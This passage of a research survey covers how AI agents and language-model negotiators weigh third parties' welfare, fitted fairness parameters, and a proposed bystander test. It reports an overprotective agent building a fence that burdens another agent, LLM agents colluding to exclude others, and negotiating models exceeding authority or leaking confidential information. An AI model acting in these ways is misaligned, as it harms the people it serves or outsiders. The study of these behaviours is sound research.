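| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch, but their rewards were unequal. Each agent wanted the others to have the apples, so a few specialised in eating them and got most of the reward. Mixed populations with a high average target avoided much of this inequality, and in Cleanup they also earned over three times as much as the altruists. This is an encouraging result for variety, especially since McKee and colleagues chose $w$ by testing altruistic populations, which should have favoured the altruists. But a target of 45° achieved almost nothing in Cleanup, so moderate concern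 for others may not be enough when helping them takes a lot of work.

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let agents learn how much to care about each other. Each agent has a loss, which is just a negative reward, and agent $i$ learns from a mixture of everyone's losses:

$$\tilde{f}_i = \sum_j m_{ji} f_j, \qquad \sum_i m_{ji} = 1.$$

Here, $m_{ji}$ is the share of agent $j$'s loss that counts towards agent $i$'s. Agent $j$ sets these shares and starts by keeping 99 percent of its loss for itself. In the reinforcement learning version, it repeatedly tries a small random change to the shares. If its mixed loss increases during the trial, it moves the shares in the opposite direction, and otherwise it leaves them alone. The shares always add to 1, so the total loss stays the same.

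D3C is designed to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total loss when selfish agents settle into their worst stable pattern, divided by the lowest possible total loss. In one example, four drivers each have a 65-minute journey. When a shortcut opens, they all take it, and the congestion lengthens the journey to 80 minutes. Ordinary learners ended up with the 80-minute journey, while D3C agents came close to the best possible average.

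In five-agent Cleanup, agents that maximised the total reward always split into two cleaners and three eaters, while D3C agents took turns and every agent earned something. The split resembles a result from Wei and colleagues, in which one agent did all the cleaning when both agents in a pair received the pair's average reward.

Gemp and colleagues also used a small game to show that maximising the total can be very unfair. One agent can take an action that lowers its own payoff by $x^2$ and raises the other's by $1.1x^2$, so the total keeps rising as the first agent loses more. D3C stopped at a loss of about 1.08 for the first agent and a gain of 1.16 for the second. The same problem arises in bargaining if A and B can take any amount from Z and turn each dollar into $1.10 for themselves. Maximising the total payoff or setting $\omega$ to 0.5 would not stop them from taking everything Z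 has, but a limit on Z's losses would.

D3C would protect a passive bystander poorly, though, because the agent that suffers a loss decides how to share it. A bystander who doesn't learn never changes the starting shares, so with three agents, A would keep counting only half a percent of Z's loss. Gemp and colleagues also tried letting agents choose whose losses to take on. That approach would suit a passive Z better, but it made little progress in their Prisoner's Dilemma.

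Shared rewards are also noisy, because A's reward changes when events unrelated to A's actions affect Z. A penalty based on what would have happened without A avoids much of this noise, provided that someone can estimate what would have happened.

### Estimating welfare and deciding who counts

An explicit term is only as good as the agent's estimate of the bystander's welfare. Suppose A thinks the deal is equally likely to cost Z $10 or nothing. The expected loss is $5, so A refuses only if $\omega$ is above 0.8. If A instead assumes the worst case, it refuses whenever $\omega$ is above 0.4, as if the harm were certain. Assuming the worst case is a reasonable precaution when the possible harm is severe, but it can lead an agent to reject a deal because of one far-fetched guess.

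The agent in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) estimates the other's reward by considering what it would receive itself if the two swapped places. This method has the same weakness as Mohamed and colleagues' reward predictions when the two value different things.

Differences in scale are another difficulty. If Z's reward is in cents and A's is in dollars, an $\omega$ of 0.5 acts like a weight of 50. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights to correct for this, but concede that the right values may be hard to find. They leave open how to get realistic estimates of what others value, though they suggest sources such as observation, simulation and crowdsourcing.

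The designer also has to decide whose welfare goes into the term and how to combine it. The general formula in *Be Considerate* doesn't need a list of names, and can cover passive systems such as waterways. Suppose A and B gain $4 each and 100 bystanders lose $4 each. If the designer gives each bystander's welfare a probability of 0.01, A counts an average loss of $4 and accepts with any $\omega$ below 1. Averaging dilutes the losses here, as it does in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. If the designer instead gives every bystander a separate weight, the losses add up, and A refuses with any weight above 0.01.

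Separate weights also let the designer favour some people over others. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving more weight to those who expect the least reward, and using a voting method to combine the views of people within a group. Either would be better than leaving the choice to whichever bargainer benefits from counting fewer people, but neither determines who should be counted.

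### Exploitation and lost deals

Gemp and colleagues partly allay the worry that selfish agents will exploit considerate ones. They prove that, in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, D3C agents end up with lower losses than selfish agents in the same group. With five of each, a D3C agent loses 8.2 and a selfish agent at least 9. But the D3C agents do well because they cooperate only with each other, a defence that a bargainer with a fixed weight on Z lacks.

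Suppose only A has the term, with an $\omega$ of 0.5. A refuses $4 for a deal that costs Z $10, but would accept anything above $5. A selfish B can offer A $5.50 of the $8 and keep $2.50. A's term for Z has then increased A's share, but Z still loses $10. If only A has the term, it needs an $\omega$ of 1 to block every deal that lowers the total. Even then, B may find another partner, which is a reason to impose a charge or limit on all the bargainers.

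B can also exploit the agent's concern for Z. If a rejection costs Z $10, as in one of Kagel and Wolfe's sessions, a responder with an $\omega$ of 0.5 would accept a deal that loses it up to $5 rather than reject. The designer could prevent this by counting only harm from deals the agent accepts, but the agent would then ignore any harm its rejections cause.

Too large a weight can also make an agent overprotective. In an example from both papers by Alamdari and colleagues, three agents are walking to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden. The garden's owner, Alice, loses 20 if someone tramples her flowers. With no weight on Alice, the agent walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 to build a fence, which also forces the third agent, Bob, to take the longer path. It builds the fence because Alice's loss of 20 now counts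 as 200, which is more than the 50 it gives up.

An agent that is penalized for its final state may also choose never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step has a negative reward, the agent doesn't discount the future and it is able to finish. If the agent does discount the future, the designer would have to check that it will finish.

The best remedy for excessive caution in bargaining may be to let A and B compensate Z. With an $\omega$ of 1, they refuse a deal that gives them $4 each and costs Z $6, even though it would raise the total by $2. If each also pays Z $3, each keeps $1 and Z loses nothing, so they accept. The deal would then satisfy even a harm limit of zero. In principle, compensation can make any deal that raises the total acceptable, as long as the bargainers can measure the loss and get the money to whoever bears it.

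## Testing language-model negotiators for concern about third parties

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest were given a written reward formula, so anyone can check whether it includes a bystander. Nobody writes one for a large language model like those behind ChatGPT. The model learns from huge amounts of text, is trained further on how to respond, and then receives instructions in a prompt. If it negotiates the sale of a house, researchers have to infer from its behaviour how much weight it gives to the tenants' interests.

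### Fitting a formula to a model's choices

The simplest approach is to have the model play the games that economists use with people. Its choices as a responder provide evidence about $\alpha$, and its choices as a dictator provide evidence about $\beta$. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes prompts for these roles. In one, the model states the smallest part of $100 that it would accept. In another, the other player receives four dollars for every dollar the model gives up from its $100.

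This multiplier separates a dislike of inequality from concern for the total, which an ordinary dictator game might not do because dictators with either motive might give half. With the multiplier, a Fehr–Schmidt dictator with a $\beta$ above 0.2 gives up exactly $20, which leaves both players with $80. A linear Charness–Rabin dictator gives away everything if $\kappa(1-\delta)$ is above 0.25.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may accept an offer in one run and reject it in the next. Researchers therefore fit a probability, such as

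$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta(U_{\text{accept}}-U_{\text{reject}})}},$$

where $\eta$ measures how closely the choices follow the utilities. Accepting $2 of $10 is worth $2-6\alpha$ and rejecting is worth 0. With an $\eta$ of 1, a responder accepts 69 percent of the time if $\alpha$ is 0.2 and 27 percent if it is 0.5. The best estimate is the pair of values that makes the observed choices most likely. One offer isn't enough, because an $\eta$ of 2 and an $\alpha$ of 0.27 also give about 69 percent, so the model has to respond to offers of several sizes.

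Fitting a formula makes sense only if the choices are reasonably consistent. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models divide points with another player 25 times at different exchange rates. On a scale where 1 means the choices fit some utility function perfectly, the models averaged between 0.968 and 0.999, compared with 0.860 to 0.967 in similar experiments with people. This is encouraging, although a perfectly selfish model would also score 1.

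*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to Google's Gemma model and reported an $\alpha$ of 0.454 and a $\beta$ of 0.542. Blanco and colleagues estimated 0.91 and 0.38 for people, so Gemma's estimates reverse the usual order. But Gemma also accepted any positive offer, so its true $\alpha$ is probably closer to zero. A responder with an $\alpha$ of 0.454 should reject offers below about 24 percent of the total.

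Gemma's estimated $\beta$ is above 0.5, the cutoff for sharing with one other player, but below 2/3, the cutoff for sharing with two. If the formula carried over, Gemma would split $10 evenly with one recipient but keep everything if there were two. A fair result in a two-player game is therefore poor evidence of how a model would treat bystanders.

### Why statements are weaker evidence than choices

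Asking a model whether a deal is fair tests what it writes about fairness. A model can write that tenants matter without any loss to its principal, the person it represents, and its training data contains plenty of such statements. Choosing between a profitable deal and the tenants' welfare at least requires a trade-off. That choice is still weaker evidence than a person's, because the model usually receives no money and the sums exist only in the prompt.

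Even a model assigned a belief about fairness may not make offers that match it. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) simulated 2,700 ultimatum games between players with assigned beliefs, such as "greedy", "fair" or "selfless". A smaller check covered four newer models, two from OpenAI and one each from Google and Anthropic. A selfless proposer should have kept at most 30 percent of the sum, but the models did not consistently do so. Each condition had only 10 simulations, so the check shows that mismatches occur but not how common they are.

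*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that choices in simple tasks can also be misleading. The study tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 sets of one-off choices and in three repeated games. In the games, the model and a scripted partner contributed to a common fund, paid to prevent a shared loss, or drew on a limited resource. Some choices also affected an environmental score that neither player received as money.

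If $X$ is the model's total payoff, $Y$ the partner's and $E$ the environmental score, the fitted utility is proportional to

$$\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\right]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E.$$

Here, $\theta_m$ is the weight on money, $\theta_a$ is the partner's share of that weight, $\theta_{eq}$ is the dislike of inequality and $\theta_{env}$ is the weight on the environment. The fit also allows for random mistakes, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last move, so that not every poor decision counts as selfishness.

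When they were not told what to value, all three models put roughly equal weight on their own and the partner's payoff in the one-off choices. In all three games, the partner's share of the weight was close to zero. The models also put less weight on the environment in the games than in the one-off choices, and in the limited-resource game that weight was close to zero for every model. Concern for inequality was near zero in both the one-off choices and the games.

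A model that passes a dictator test may therefore behave selfishly once it has a strategy to work out. The difference may arise because the game prompts disclosed the partner's fixed rule, which could have made the partner look less like a person. The inequality result also calls for some caution, because the formula gives the same weight to being ahead and being behind. If a model disliked being behind but liked being ahead, the two preferences could partly cancel out.

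### Rewording the game and changing the persona

A fitted weight should stay the same when the wording of a prompt changes but the payoffs don't. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) proposes testing this with different system prompts and neutral rewordings of the dictator game. When Wang and colleagues replaced open-ended answers with multiple choice, the outputs of all four models changed significantly in about half of the behavioural games. Assigning a persona, such as an occupation, changed the models' preferences but not their consistency. A model can thus act as if it had a stable utility function within each prompt, even if that function changes between prompts.

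Personas can also test whether the method detects motives at all. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas with different priorities and compared the intended weights with the fitted ones, which had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. Personas told to care only about the environment had average environmental weights of 0.985 in the shared-loss game and 0.879 in the common-fund game, but only 0.423 in the limited-resource game. Explicit instructions clearly help, but a designer can't assume they work equally well in every setting.

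*General Social Agents* (2025) compares people's choices in six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games with those of models given parameters for efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion. It also gives other models irrelevant preferences, such as a liking for taxidermy, which is a good control for persona effects. If a taxidermy persona changes the division of money as much as a fairness persona does, the change is weak evidence about fairness.

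In trust games, a model must also respond to another player. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard. A sender with 12 points could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the receiver could return any number of points. Without an assigned persona, all three models sent points, which a purely selfish sender facing a selfish receiver would not do. Telling the models to be selfish or unselfish affected the results more than the choice of model or game version did.

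The models' reactions to the other player's moves and to rule changes looked random rather than stable. For example, ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more points when the game had several rounds, as theory predicts, but Bard did not. These models date from late 2023 and early 2024, so the result may not apply to current ones. The 600 to 700 one-shot games for each model and persona are also a smaller sample than they appear, because Ou and colleagues collected 30 games per query, which leaves only about 20 to 23 separate queries.

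### Negotiating on someone's behalf

People seem to judge a model that acts for someone at least as strictly as they judge a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, recruited 2,658 people in the UK and the US to rate how socially appropriate various decisions were. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect perceived norms rather than private opinions. They rated dictator offers from a model as less appropriate than the same offers from a person, although the most common response was the same. They also rated rejecting an ultimatum offer as more appropriate when the offer came from a model than when it came from a person, and rejecting a person's offer as no less appropriate when a model did it than when a person did. The ratings cover only the two sides of a division, so they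 don't show what people think a model owes to a bystander.

Studies of delegated bargaining mostly judge a model by what it wins for its principal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models bargained as buyers and sellers in 9,840 negotiations over a quantity and a payment. They reached agreement in 98.9 percent of them and captured 95.4 percent of the maximum joint profit, before counting the cost of delay. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-tier models and none for the strongest.

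The division of the profit is weak evidence of the models' motives. When models from the same provider bargained with each other, buyers got on average 40 percent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. But the patience assigned to each side in the prompts accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design could explain. An even split may therefore mean only that both sides had similar instructions.

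Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, told ten recent models to maximise their own gains and varied what they knew about each other. In one game, a seller with cost $c$ and a buyer with value $v$ bargained over a price $p$. Failure to agree scored 0, and an agreement scored

$$W=\frac{4(v-p)(p-c)}{(v-c)^2}.$$

If the cost is $40 and the value is $80, a price of $60 scores 1 and a price of $50 scores 0.75. With up to six messages, revealing the exact cost and value, instead of only whether a profitable price existed, raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. The score doesn't count effects on anyone but the buyer and seller, so a sale at $60 would still score 1 if it cost a neighbour $500.

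*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), a benchmark of an agent's legal duties, also doesn't test for concern about third parties. Liu tested 17 models in negotiations over issues such as refunds and rental deposits. An agent succeeded if it reached the right outcome without accepting terms below its principal's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. Success rates ranged from 6 to 75 percent, and 48 percent of all agreements breached at least one duty. None of these duties is owed to third parties, so an agent could pass while agreeing to a deal that harms a neighbour.

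### Tests that include a third party

Some experiments make a language model an observer. In *Outraged AI* (2025), the model watches one player divide money with another over 60 trials and can punish unfairness. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also has a third-party punishment game, in which one participant makes no decisions. These games can measure whether a model gives up points to punish someone for mistreating another, but not whether it would give up a profitable deal of its own.

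In Abels and colleagues' games, the model could earn money by worsening an environmental score, which is closer to making a deal that harms a third party. The low fitted weights are a bad sign for anyone relying on a model to consider outsiders without being prompted. But the score is an abstract number, and a model might respond differently to a named person who loses money.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) studies bargaining among three representatives, each told to maximise its own constituency's payoff. One proposes a final plan and all three vote, under either majority rule or unanimity. In some games, a plan benefits two constituencies and hurts the third, whose representative may publicly request a different plan. Under majority rule, that representative can vote against the plan but can't stop the other two from passing it, so it is almost a bystander.

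In one condition, the proposer also sees how many constituencies would gain from each plan. For a plan $p$ and a fallback $s$, this is

$$G(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}\{u_i(p)>u_i(s)\},$$

where each term is 1 if constituency $i$ gains and 0 otherwise. The count is easy to understand, but it treats a loss of $1 and a loss of $1,000 alike. An experimenter could turn the game into a bystander test by taking away the third constituency's vote. If the proposer spares that constituency only when it needs its vote, the apparent concern is strategic.

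Outsiders need a separate score because harm to them may not appear in the negotiators' own scores. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let two models in a group of four form an alliance in Cleanup, a game in which agents must clean a river before apples can grow. Afterwards, the excluded models' total scores largely stopped rising, while the allies continued to earn rewards. The excluded models were players rather than bystanders, however. The experiment also used small models and only three random seeds, so the result may not carry over to stronger negotiators.

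### A protocol with a bystander

An experimenter can adapt the human designs by having a model negotiate for a principal against a scripted counterpart. The prompt should state the rule the counterpart follows, so the model doesn't have to guess how it will respond. The prompt should also describe the bystander as a person who will receive the stated payoff, and the model should answer a question about everyone's payoffs before it decides.

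The first stage measures $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in two-player games, with several offer sizes and multipliers. In the second stage, the model divides $120 among its principal, a responder and a passive bystander, with no minimum payment. In one condition, the responder sees the whole division and accepts if it gets at least $40 and the bystander gets at least $20. In the other condition, the responder sees only its own share and requires $40. A model that gives the bystander $20 in the first condition and nothing in the second gives the money only to get the responder to accept.

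The third stage reuses the harmful deals suggested earlier for human bargainers, which pay each side $4 and cost the bystander $1, $10 or $40 when everyone starts with $50. In half of the trials, the only alternative is no deal. In the other half, the model can instead choose a harmless deal that pays each principal $3, and the counterpart accepts either deal. For a Fehr–Schmidt bargainer who includes the bystander, the harmless deal is better if

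$$4-\frac{\beta}{2}(4+h)<3-\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot3,$$

where $h$ is the bystander's loss. This simplifies to $\beta>2/(1+h)$. The table compares this threshold with the one for walking away.

| Bystander's loss | β needed to walk away | β needed to choose the harmless deal |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| $10 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| $40 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

If Gemma's reported $\beta$ of 0.542 applied here, Gemma would accept the deal that costs the bystander $10 when the alternative was nothing, but would choose the harmless deal when it was available. If it chose the harmful deal both times, it would probably be leaving the bystander out of the comparison. If it avoided even the $1 loss, that would suggest, as it would in people, that it follows a rule against harm.

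The experimenter should run every stage under each of three instructions: one that sets no objective, one that tells the model to get as much as possible for its principal, and one that also tells it not to make others worse off. A model that harms the bystander only under the second instruction may be following its prompt, which is a different problem from lacking concern by default. The experimenter should also start a new conversation for each decision and repeat the tests with reworded prompts, reordered options and an irrelevant persona.

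Experimenters should report the principal's gain, the counterpart's gain and the bystander's loss separately, along with the share of invalid answers. A model that often refuses to answer may look harmless if they count each refusal as a rejected deal.
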